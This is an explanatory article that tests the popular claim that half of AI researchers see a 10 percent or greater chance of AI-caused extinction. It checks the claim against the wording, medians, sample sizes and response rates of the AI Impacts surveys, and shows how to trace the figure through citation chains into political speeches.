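# How Expert-Survey Probabilities of AI Catastrophe Travelled into Political Rhetoric

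## The claim about AI researchers and extinction, and the surveys behind it

Since 2022, campaigners, journalists and legislators have repeated, in roughly this form, the claim that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10 percent or greater chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. The claim comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California. The surveys' questions and results were narrower than the claim suggests.

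The sentence suits a speech because it is short and its number comes from experts rather than from the politician. A number also makes a vague danger sound definite. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* covered the alarm that followed a resignation at the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. The reporter remarked that the probabilities in circulation sounded precise, and then asked how exactly software would kill 8.3 billion people. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in the article that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof. Her objection applies only partly to a survey statistic, because anyone can check what researchers wrote on a questionnaire, even though nobody can check today whether the chance of extinction is 10 percent.

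Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, thinks the answers are worth hearing because they show that some people who work in AI worry about it destroying humanity. She writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys that people had often assumed nobody in the field did. In a speech, the statistic can likewise correct listeners who suppose that only outsiders are worried.

AI Impacts' own summary of its 2023 survey is more guarded than the speeches. The group wrote that "a third to a half" of participants gave 10 percent or more to "human extinction or similar". That range starts below half, and "or similar" includes outcomes other than extinction.

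### AI Impacts and its four surveys

AI Impacts describes itself, on the web page for its latest results (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*), as a research project on decision-relevant questions about the future of AI. Pillay (2024), profiling Grace for TIME, calls her the group's co-founder. She has led all four editions of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, though not alone. The paper on the 2022 and 2023 editions has nine authors, including people at the universities of Bonn and Oxford and some with no institutional affiliation.

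They survey people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Until 2022 these were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML; in 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. Most of the questionnaire is not about extinction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked when AI would manage each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. They also asked when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Extinction comes up in two places. In the extremely-bad-outcome question, respondents divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extinction-or-disempowerment questions ask, in several wordings, for the chance that AI causes human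 extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| Edition (year fielded) | People contacted | Respondents | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | fewer than 2,350 (inferred) | 352 | May 2017 |
| 2022 | about 4,300 (inferred) | 738 | 2022 |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | January 2024 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | September 2026 |

The two inferred numbers are based on response rates in the FAQ, which were about 17 percent for 2022 and, for 2016, somewhat more than the 15 percent of 2023. The 2022 results first appeared in a blog post that Grace herself calls terse, and were published in a peer-reviewed journal only in October 2025, together with the 2023 results. The 2022 survey is also cited under different author names. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, cites it as Grace et al.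 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review that counts these surveys among the major ones in the field, cites it as Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Grace. Anyone looking for citations of the 2022 figures needs to search for both.

The table's details on the fieldwork for the 2024 edition come from a secondary source, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. According to the article, researchers answered in December 2024, and 1,580 of the 2,052 replies remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The popular claim fits this edition best, since 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, though the question covered extinction or disempowerment and not extinction alone.

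The last column is important for tracing the claim. If a legislator quoted it in the summer of 2023, it could only have come from the 2016 or 2022 edition, even if a later edition matches it well. Nobody outside the team's circle could have used the 2024 edition during the roughly 21 months between its fieldwork and its publication.

Grace discusses funding in the FAQ that AI Impacts posted in October 2025. She writes that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. Much of what it raises for the survey goes to the respondents, at $50 each, or about $100,000 for 2,000 people. The payments are meant to reduce non-response bias, which arises when people with certain views are more likely to answer than others, and it would be odd to spend that much on removing a bias only to introduce one for a donor's sake. This is a fair point about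 motive, but Grace does not name any funders in the FAQ.

Grace acknowledges that the affiliations on the survey invitations link the team to the AI safety community, whose work is to prevent catastrophes from AI. In 2022 she sent invitations listing various combinations of affiliations, including the University of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president now argues that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone.

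### Reading the figures

The median is the middle value when all answers are put in order, so half the respondents answered at or above it. The mean, or ordinary average, can be far from the median if some people give very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that reused one of the 2023 edition's extinction-or-disempowerment questions, reports that the 2023 answers to it had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Five people who answered 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 percent would produce the same median and mean.

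Two of those five gave 10 percent or more. A speaker could therefore truthfully say that the group's typical member sees a 5 percent chance, that its average estimate is 16 percent, or that 40 percent of its members put the chance at 10 percent or higher. The claim about half of AI researchers is of the last kind. It means that the median is at least 10 percent, so it is false for any question where the median was 5 percent.

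Median probabilities for a set of outcomes need not sum to 100 percent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, gives medians of 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent for five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from best to worst. Each respondent had to divide 100 percent among the outcomes, but the medians sum to 80 because each was calculated separately. No single respondent can therefore have given all five figures.

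Grace and her co-authors show most questions to a random subset of respondents, which keeps the questionnaire short and lets them test whether wording changes the answers. In 2023 most questions went to between 5 and 50 percent of respondents. This random assignment has confused more readers than the median has. The question with the median of 5 percent had 1,321 answers from a survey of 2,778 people because only some of them were shown it, but a reader who sees just those two numbers may conclude that half the respondents refused to answer. On average 96 percent of the people who saw one of the standard questions answered it, by AI Impacts' count, and at least 95 percent of all respondents answered some version of each type of question that mentioned extinction.

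Putting a question to only some respondents makes the result less precise. When about half of 1,321 randomly chosen respondents give an answer, the share among all respondents probably lies within 3 percentage points of that. With 150 respondents, the margin grows to about 8 points, so this matters most for the smaller editions. The margin accounts only for chance in selecting among people who took part, not for how the much larger number who never replied would have answered.

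A personal estimate, by contrast, is a probability that one named person states, often called p(doom). In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) took its headline from that number. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he presented the estimate as his own view, that Anthropic has assigned no such probability, and that he considers the risk from today's models low.

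Hubinger's 10 percent is easily confused with the 10 percent in the survey claim. His is an estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years. In the survey claim, 10 percent is a threshold that a certain share of respondents reached or passed, mostly on questions that had no deadline and included disempowerment. A survey result also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience of an event at Harvard, asked a lightly adapted version of the question beforehand, gave a median answer in the 40 to 60 percent band. The paper attributes the difference from the earlier survey largely to who chose to attend, along with changes in the wording and answer format and the two years that had passed.

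### Tracing the figure

Survey figures generally reach legislators through the press and public talks. AI Impacts publishes a table of results and a summary. The surveys have always attracted publicity. According to Grace, the paper on the 2016 edition was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Journalists and campaigners take one number from the table and use it in articles, op-eds and talks, usually with fewer qualifications. A legislator who quotes the number may have found it in any of these sources, or in a staff memo based on one of them. Personal estimates, which don't come from a survey, reach legislators' speeches more directly, through a post or an interview.

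This sequence of documents and speeches, each taking the figure from an earlier one, is a citation chain. Reconstructing it takes six steps.

1. Check the source. Find the questionnaire and the results for every edition that was public when the speaker spoke, and write down the exact question, the number of people who answered it and the result.
2. Judge how much weight the answers can bear. Even a perfect quotation may lean on them too hard; Grace and colleagues themselves point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting.
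3. Collect the retellings with their dates and their exact words, from transcripts or recordings where these exist, because a summary of a speech tends to repair the very slips that are useful.
4. Find each speaker's source. Some name it. For the others the evidence is wording and timing, and sometimes an office will simply answer the question.
5. Sort the errors by what happened to the figure on the way, and separate those that change its meaning from those that only make it shorter.
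6. Test for influence, by looking for a decision that came out differently because of the figure.

The order matters because an investigator who begins with the speeches will end up comparing them with one another, and the most common version will start to look like the correct one.

Uptake, the appearance of a figure in a speech or document, is different from influence, which is a change in what someone decided because of the figure. If a senator has already drafted a bill and then adds the statistic to the speech introducing it, that is uptake and quite possibly nothing more. There can also be influence without uptake, as when a staff member reads the survey and changes her advice but never mentions the number to anyone. Counting quotations therefore cannot settle whether the figure changed anything. Showing influence requires a recorded position from before the person encountered the figure,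 a different position afterwards, and evidence linking the change to the figure.

The best evidence of a speaker's source is often a mistake or odd wording that also appears in another version of the claim. Two writers who give the same correct figure may each have looked it up, but if they make the same unusual mistake, probably one copied the other or both copied a third. Editors of ancient texts use shared errors in this way to work out which manuscript a scribe copied.

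AI Impacts itself may have supplied a marker of this kind. It describes the 2024 edition as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 1,580 respondents for 2024 and 2,778 for 2023. The phrase may be left over from the 2023 edition, which the team had described the same way. A reporter who compared the numbers would not call the 2024 survey the largest, so if the claim appears in a news story, it most likely comes from that page or from someone who had read it.

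Legitimate variants of a figure can help trace a claim to its source, just as mistakes can. From the 2022 answers, the team first calculated that HLMI had an even chance of arriving by 2059, then changed the year to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. A claim that uses 2059 therefore suggests the original 2022 report as its source, while 2060 suggests the preprint of January 2024 or something later. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the preprint mentions the older number in a footnote, and Portfolio still printed 2059 in October 2026.

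A shared error is stronger evidence that two versions of a claim are related when people are unlikely to make it on their own. "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is a long phrase, and almost anyone saying it aloud will shorten it to "extinction", so two senators could both do so independently. A shared wrong year, misattributed survey or peculiar turn of phrase is much better evidence. Even then, the match shows only that the two versions are related. Dates are needed to establish which came first, and both may come from a source that nobody has found yet.

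## Checking what the surveys asked and what they found

Four questions in the AI Impacts surveys bear on the claim, and none of them is about extinction alone.

### The wording of the questions

The extremely-bad-outcome question dates from 2016. Respondents have to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist", then divide 100 percent among the five outcomes to judge its overall impact on humanity "in the long run".

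The opening assumption that HLMI will arrive makes every answer conditional. A researcher who sees a 50 percent chance that HLMI ever arrives, and a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad result if it does, would answer 10 percent, even though she puts the overall chance of catastrophe by this route at 5 percent. The worst outcome is labelled "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", which gives extinction only as an example. A respondent who expects people to survive indefinitely under a machine-run tyranny can therefore count that outcome under the same label.

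In 2022 AI Impacts added direct questions about extinction. Each begins "What probability do you put on" and continues in one of these ways:

- The general wording: "future AI advances" causing humanity's extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of it.
- The control wording: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing that same outcome.
- The hundred-year wording, new in 2023: the general wording with "within the next 100 years" added at the end.

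No respondent saw more than one of these. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace explains that the team added disempowerment because it was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, even if some people stayed alive. She concedes that nobody can tell from the answers how much of a respondent's probability was for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the fraction is low, since a number of people used the write-in boxes to name other dangers. She writes that circulating the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

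Grace and colleagues find that the two types of question got similar answers. They think this might mean that respondents who gave some probability to "extremely bad" outcomes mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind, rather than a milder disaster. Even then, the answers would not separate extinction from disempowerment.

AI Impacts' wiki page *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the 2023 questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Differences in results between years therefore come from the people who answered or from chance, and only rarely from changes in wording.

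### The results

The 2022 and 2023 figures below come from the preprint by Grace and colleagues. The 2016 median comes from the FAQ, which gives no other 2016 result for this question. Most of the 2024 figures come from Portfolio, which gives none for the extremely-bad-outcome question. The median for the combined 2024 answers comes from *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

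| Edition | Question | Number answering | Median | Mean | Share giving 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Extremely bad outcome | – | 5% | – | at most 50% (inferred) |
| 2022 | Extremely bad outcome | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022 | General wording | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | at most 50% (inferred) |
| 2022 | Control wording | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | at least 50% (inferred) |
| 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
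| 2023 | General wording | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41 to 50% (inferred) |
| 2023 | Control wording | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% (inferred) |
| 2023 | Hundred-year wording | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41 to 50% (inferred) |
| 2024 | General wording | – | 10% | 18.3% | at least 50% (inferred) |
| 2024 | All three extinction wordings combined | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

The inferred shares of respondents who gave 10 percent or more follow from the medians. The share is at least half where the median is 10 percent and at most half where it is 5 percent. For 2023, Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more, "depending on how we asked". The 51.4 percent figure must come from the control wording, the only one whose median reached 10 percent.

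The preprint at one point describes these respondents as giving "a greater than 10% chance", while its abstract uses "at least" and a figure caption uses "10% or higher". The medians show that "at least" is correct. If 51.4 percent of the 661 people who saw the control wording had answered above 10 percent, their median would also have been above 10 percent, but it was exactly 10. The difference matters because survey respondents favor round numbers, and many answer exactly 10 percent.

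Other slips in the source documents could confuse or help someone tracing the figure. A footnote to the FAQ labels the 2023 medians "2022". The preprint's sentence about the fall from 48 percent omits the later figure, 38 percent, so a reader has to find it elsewhere. The figure of 48 percent also refers to two different results. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. In 2023, 48 percent of the optimists, meaning those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, gave it at least a 5 percent chance. The second result is in the preprint's abstract, where a hurried reader is most likely to pick it up.

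### How a median of 5 percent fits with 48 percent giving 10 or more

In 2022, the median answer to the extremely-bad-outcome question was 5 percent, and 48 percent of those who answered it chose 10 percent or more. Both figures can come from the same set of answers, as the following 25 invented answers show.

| Invented answer | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
| 1% | 3 |
| 2% | 2 |
| 3% | 1 |
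| 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 30% | 1 |
| 40% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 60% | 1 |

The median of 25 answers, listed in order, is the thirteenth. In the table, the first ten people gave 3 percent or less and the next three gave 5 percent, so the median is 5 percent. The other twelve people, 48 percent of the group, gave 10 percent or more. The mean is 14 percent, as it was in the real survey.

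If one of the people who wrote 5 had written 10, the median, which is the thirteenth answer, would have doubled to 10, because nobody in the table chose 6, 7, 8 or 9. The share giving 10 or more would have risen from 48 to 52 percent. When answers cluster on round numbers, the median stays the same through small shifts in opinion and then jumps.

Something similar probably happened between the last two editions. On the general wording, the median rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024. A headline writer could truthfully report that as a doubling, but researchers in the later survey were only somewhat more worried. The mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Combining the three 2023 wordings, weighted by the number of people who answered each, puts the share giving 10 percent or more between 44 and 48 percent, compared with 51 percent in 2024.

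A median also doesn't show how widely the answers vary. On the general wording, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points in both 2022 and 2023, so about one respondent in four must have answered 19 percent or more. For the December 2024 survey, the commentator Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* puts the lower quartile at 1 percent, the median at 10 percent and the upper quartile at 25 percent. That agrees with Portfolio's report that 26 percent of respondents gave at least 25 percent. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which is a fair description of the spread and a reason to be careful with claims about what "AI researchers believe".

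### Testing the claim against each question

No edition of the AI Impacts survey asked about human extinction by itself, so none supports the literal claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent or greater chance of human extinction from AI. The useful test is to read "extinction" as whatever the question covered and check whether half of respondents gave that at least a 10 percent chance.

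Responses to the control wording support the statement that about half of the researchers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In 2022 the median was 10 percent, so at least half of the 162 respondents gave 10 percent or more. In 2023, 51 percent of 661 respondents did so. The 2024 edition also supports the statement, both on the general wording and on all three wordings combined.

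The claim is nearly true of the 2022 question about extremely bad outcomes, since a speech can reasonably round 48 percent to half. But respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist, and they were judging a category of outcomes that included extinction as an example.

The claim is false for the same question a year later, when the share had fallen to 38 percent, a drop too large to put down to chance. The 2023 team also invited authors from more venues, but this does not seem to explain the drop. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences used before, held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

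Respondents who gave 10 percent or more were also a minority for the general wording in 2022 and 2023 and the hundred-year wording in 2023, though perhaps not by much. In 2023 their share was at most about 9 points short of half. The 2016 median of 5 percent means they were a minority that year too, but it doesn't show how large a minority.

Whether the claim was true has depended on when someone made it. A speaker in the summer of 2023 could defend "half" by pointing to 48 percent on one question, or to a median of 10 percent on another that 162 people had answered. From January 2024 the newest results ran from 38 to 51 percent, so "half" reported only the top of that range. Since September 2026 the newest figure has been 51 percent, so the number in the old claim is right again.

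Oddly, the support in 2022 and 2023 came from the control wording. Extinction through a failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer in both years was 10 percent among people who saw the control wording and 5 percent among those who saw the general wording. No individual was inconsistent, since each person saw only one version. But the versions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. The most likely explanation is that mentioning a loss of control made the danger easier to picture.

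In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers asked the general question gave a median of 5 percent for the chance of catastrophe, while the median for the question about loss of control was 10 percent. The 10 percent figure therefore can't be defended as a minimum for the overall risk researchers reported. A campaigner could argue that researchers who see a 10 percent chance through loss of control must see at least 10 percent overall, much as Grace reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ that researchers who see a 5 percent chance within a hundred years presumably see at least 5 percent for all time. The logic is sound, but the answers to the general question don't match it. Anyone quoting the 10 percent median from those years needs to say which question it belongs to.

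### The supposed 4 percent response rate

Critics of the 2022 edition have objected that its figures come from too few people. The team contacted 4,271 researchers, and 738 (17 percent) replied. Of those, 149 answered the question in its general wording and 162 in its control wording. Critics reported a response rate of about 4 percent because they divided these two numbers by the 4,271 people contacted, which gives 3.5 and 3.8 percent.

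A response rate is the number of people who answered divided by the number who had the chance to answer. The critics divided the number who answered a single question by all 4,271 people contacted. But the team showed that question only to a random fraction of respondents, so most of the 4,271 would not have seen it even if they had all taken part.

Call that fraction *f*. Then *f* × 738 people received the question, and if all 4,271 had taken part, *f* × 4,271 people would have received it. The response rate for the question is the first number divided by the second:

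(*f* × 738) ÷ (*f* × 4,271) = 738 ÷ 4,271 = 17 percent

Showing a question to fewer people does not lower its response rate, because the number of people asked and the number of answers fall by the same fraction. If all 4,271 researchers had replied and 22 percent of them had received the control wording (162 is 22 percent of 738), about 940 people would have answered it. The critics' method would divide 940 by 4,271 and give a response rate of 22 percent, even though everyone had replied.

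The critics' method also gives several response rates for the same survey. In 2023 the team had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. The critics' method would give 7 percent for the general wording and 3.5 percent for the hundred-year wording. The two rates differ only because the team gave the general wording to twice as many people.

The critics' objection would hold if many respondents had seen the extinction questions and skipped them, since those who answered might then be the worried ones. In its reply, AI Impacts denies that this happened. The most-skipped standard question in 2023 asked when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, and 90 percent of the people who saw it answered. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the last page. The counts in the table are consistent with this, since each respondent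 in 2023 was supposed to receive one of the three extinction wordings, and the answers to them add up to 2,637, or 95 percent of all respondents.

That reply is about the 2023 survey, but the complaint was about 2022. In 2022 the two extinction wordings received 311 answers in total, or 42 percent of the 738 respondents, so the assurance that nearly everyone answered some version of the question does not apply to that edition. Random assignment can explain the low number, because the team also gave most questions to only a subset of respondents in 2022. Grace also describes the two editions as very similar in method. But the skipping rates in the FAQ are from 2023, and applying them to 2022 means assuming that the editions were similar in this respect too.

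Grace also works out a worst case for 2023, in which the 5 percent of people who dropped out were the least concerned, and the least concerned 5 percent of those remaining skipped the extinction question. She finds that the medians would still be 5 percent. Under the same assumptions, the popular claim about half the respondents would fail. The missing people would all have answered below 10 percent, so the share answering 10 percent or more on the control wording would fall from 51.4 percent to about 46 percent. There is no reason to think the worst case happened.

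The actual response rates were 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023. To judge whether these are low, Grace cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton that found a median of 26 percent across 199 surveys. From that analysis, Grace expected about 10 percent for mailings to more than 20,000 people, so 15 percent was a good result for the 2023 mailing of about 20,000. The 2022 mailing was a fifth of that size, so the 10 percent expectation does not apply, and its 17 percent looks less impressive beside the median of 26. According to the FAQ, another recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, did have a response rate of 4 percent. Response rates do not measure whether the people who ignored the invitation think differently from those who accepted it.

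### What the small groups cost

The critics were right that 149 and 162 are small numbers, and in 2022 the resulting uncertainty was large enough to matter.

In 2022, the mean answer was 15.7 percent on one wording and 20.5 percent on the control wording. Individual answers varied so widely that the 95 percent margin of error on that 4.8-point difference is a little over 5 points either way, so the data could not establish that the control wording drew higher answers. A speaker who contrasted the 5 percent median with the 10 percent median was citing a difference that might have reversed with a different sample of respondents.

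The 2023 edition repeated both questions with about nine times as many people for the general wording and four times as many for the control wording. The medians were again 5% and 10%. The difference between the means was smaller, at 3.2 percentage points, but its margin of error also shrank, to about 2.3 points, so chance is no longer a good explanation for the difference. Readers who think the 2022 groups were too small can use the 2023 figures, which are nearly the same.

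The results are so close to half that their margins of error matter. The figure was 48 percent in 2022 and 51.4 percent on the control wording in 2023, each with a margin of about 4 points. In 2024 it was 51 percent, with a margin of about 2.5 points. The true figure in each case could be slightly above or below half, so it is fair to summarize any of these results as "about half" but not as "most AI researchers."

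## Judging how much weight the survey answers can bear

In the 2023 survey, 51 percent of the 661 researchers who saw the control wording gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A legislator who quotes this result is accurately reporting what some researchers wrote. Whether it is good evidence for a law depends on how well the respondents represent the field, how much the wording affected their answers, and whether people who build AI systems can predict what those systems will do to humanity. The survey is fairly strong on the first point and weaker on the other two.

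### Who answered and who did not

In 2023, 85 percent of the researchers with working addresses did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate the field's worry. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave far higher answers, which suggests that self-selection can have a large effect.

AI Impacts told its invitees less about the subject of its survey. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, although it linked to past editions and listed the team's affiliations. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that people could see only three pages of questions before they had to answer something, and that extinction first comes up on the third. According to Grace and colleagues, 3,270 people opened the questionnaire and 492 answered nothing. Even if all 492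 left because of the extinction question, which is unlikely, they were only 15 percent of those who opened it.

The team also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely. Most of these gaps make little difference to the extinction figures. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median of 5 percent. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but were only about a tenth of invitees. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for Europe and North America, so a survey with more of them would have looked more alarming.

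Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not respond to her invitation. She suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article on reactions to the 2023 edition, that such surveys attract junior people with less email. The citation figures support her point about who replies, but highly cited respondents gave much the same answers as the rest. Of all respondents, 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, as did 56 percent of those with over 10,000 citations. The share was lower, at 48 percent, among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

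Comparing employers and citation counts cannot show whether people who answered the survey held different opinions from otherwise similar people who didn't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had read the questions and declined because many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace knows of a few such refusals. In 2024 the team gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could explain why. Twelve people used it, which is too few to base any estimate on. Two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

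Grace's best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents, so committed worriers did not produce that median. The popular claim, however, is true only if half the field put the chance at 10 percent or higher, and at least half of this group put it lower.

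A little arithmetic shows what non-response could do to the claim. Respondents were 15 percent of the people contacted, and 51.4 percent of those who saw the control wording gave 10 percent or more. Suppose the other 85 percent would have done so only half as often, at 25.7 percent. The share in the whole group would then be

0.15 × 51.4 + 0.85 × 25.7 = 29.6 percent

Even with a bias that severe, three in ten researchers would put the probability at 10 percent or higher. But the claim that half of them do would be false if the share among nonrespondents were slightly below 50 percent.

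The list of invitees also has gaps. Portfolio reports that the team thinks it probably reaches too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues where the team collects names. Mitchell objects that the list omits the main conferences on AI ethics.

### How far wording moves the answers

The survey's oddest result is the gap between two of its forecasts. In 2023 respondents put an even chance of HLMI at 2047 and an even chance of "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, at 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation consists of tasks and machines that do every task better should also do every job better. The gap was more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022 as well, and Portfolio gives 56 years for the 2024 edition (2042 and 2098).

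Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the difference between the HLMI and labor answers. They note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The labor question also came after questions about four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and about which job would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make automation seem further off than thinking about "tasks" does. The format of the question also affected the answers. People asked for the year in which HLMI would reach a 50 percent chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

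The gap suggests that many respondents have no settled forecast before they read the question and work one out on the spot, partly from its wording. They probably do the same when the subject is extinction. The gap also makes the hundred-year wording hard to interpret. By 2123, a hundred years after the survey, machines that outperform people at everything would have existed for 76 years if the HLMI date is right, but for only seven if the labor date is.

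Grace and colleagues reply that their four questions about extinction-level outcomes got similar answers, with medians of 5 or 10 percent and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents giving a probability of 10 percent or more. These answers varied much less than the dates did.

The means differ more, at 9 percent for an extremely bad outcome and 14 to 19 percent on the other three questions. "Extremely bad" is the broader category, so it should have received the higher number. The format may explain the lower figure, since respondents had to split 100 percent among five outcomes, which left less for each, but could write any number on the other questions.

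All four questions ask for a percentage, which may itself push answers up. Grace and colleagues cite work by Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other group's. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace doubts that this undermines her figures. She argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001 percent would write 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave somewhat higher numbers, but their numbers should be lower if more thought corrects the error. Both points are reasonable, but the four wordings can't be used to test for the effect. The team could test for it by giving the "1 in X" format to a random part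 of its next sample.

Dietterich complained to Scientific American that some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Of the four questions about catastrophe, only the extremely-bad-outcome question does so, and the other three drew higher numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took the survey and regretted it, objected that the questions don't specify how humanity would die out. His objection is harder to answer, because a respondent who fears engineered viruses and one who fears machines that escape control may write the same number, but a legislator would need different laws for each.

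Some critics suspect that the framing reflects who paid for the research. Funders of AI Impacts include backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the funders of the 2022 and 2023 research. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. Funders may well influence which questions a research group asks, but they did not choose the respondents' answers.

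### What AI researchers know about AI risk

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, since nobody asks them to justify their numbers. Grace and colleagues estimate that the whole questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes, which supports his doubt.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) studied how well AI experts know the arguments about risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. Two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program that also funded the study. Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms. They also said how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, before and after reading a short text.

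"Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running. It is central to the case that advanced AI could threaten humanity, but 63 percent of the sample had never heard of it or knew only the name. Fifty-eight percent knew as little about "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, which Field wrongly describes in the abstract as the share who had heard of it.

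People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the familiar group had only about 25 people, so that 15 percent is about four people.

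Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but it may equally be that worry leads people to read it. The safety researchers in the sample know the terms and are concerned about AI risk as part of their work, so their presence alone would produce some correlation between familiarity and concern. Reading one of the short texts had no clear effect on respondents' opinions. Field also acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

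Field's results give readers less reason to defer to claims about what "AI researchers believe", because someone can be very good at training neural networks without having met the main arguments about extinction. But the results do not show that the AI Impacts figures are too high. In the 2023 edition, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 percent for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought little about them.

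### The record of expert forecasts

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts have often forecast poorly in their own fields. They add that their respondents disagree so widely that most must be far from the truth, although the average of many bad guesses can still be good.

The changes in the surveys' dates give some idea of how good this average is. The forecast year for an even chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 edition, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date moved by one year between the first two of these editions, which were six years apart, and then by thirteen in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasters who had expected such progress would not have needed to revise so much. The revisions also went in different directions, since 15 of the 18 individual tasks that the team has asked about since 2016 had later dates in the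 newer editions than in the first.

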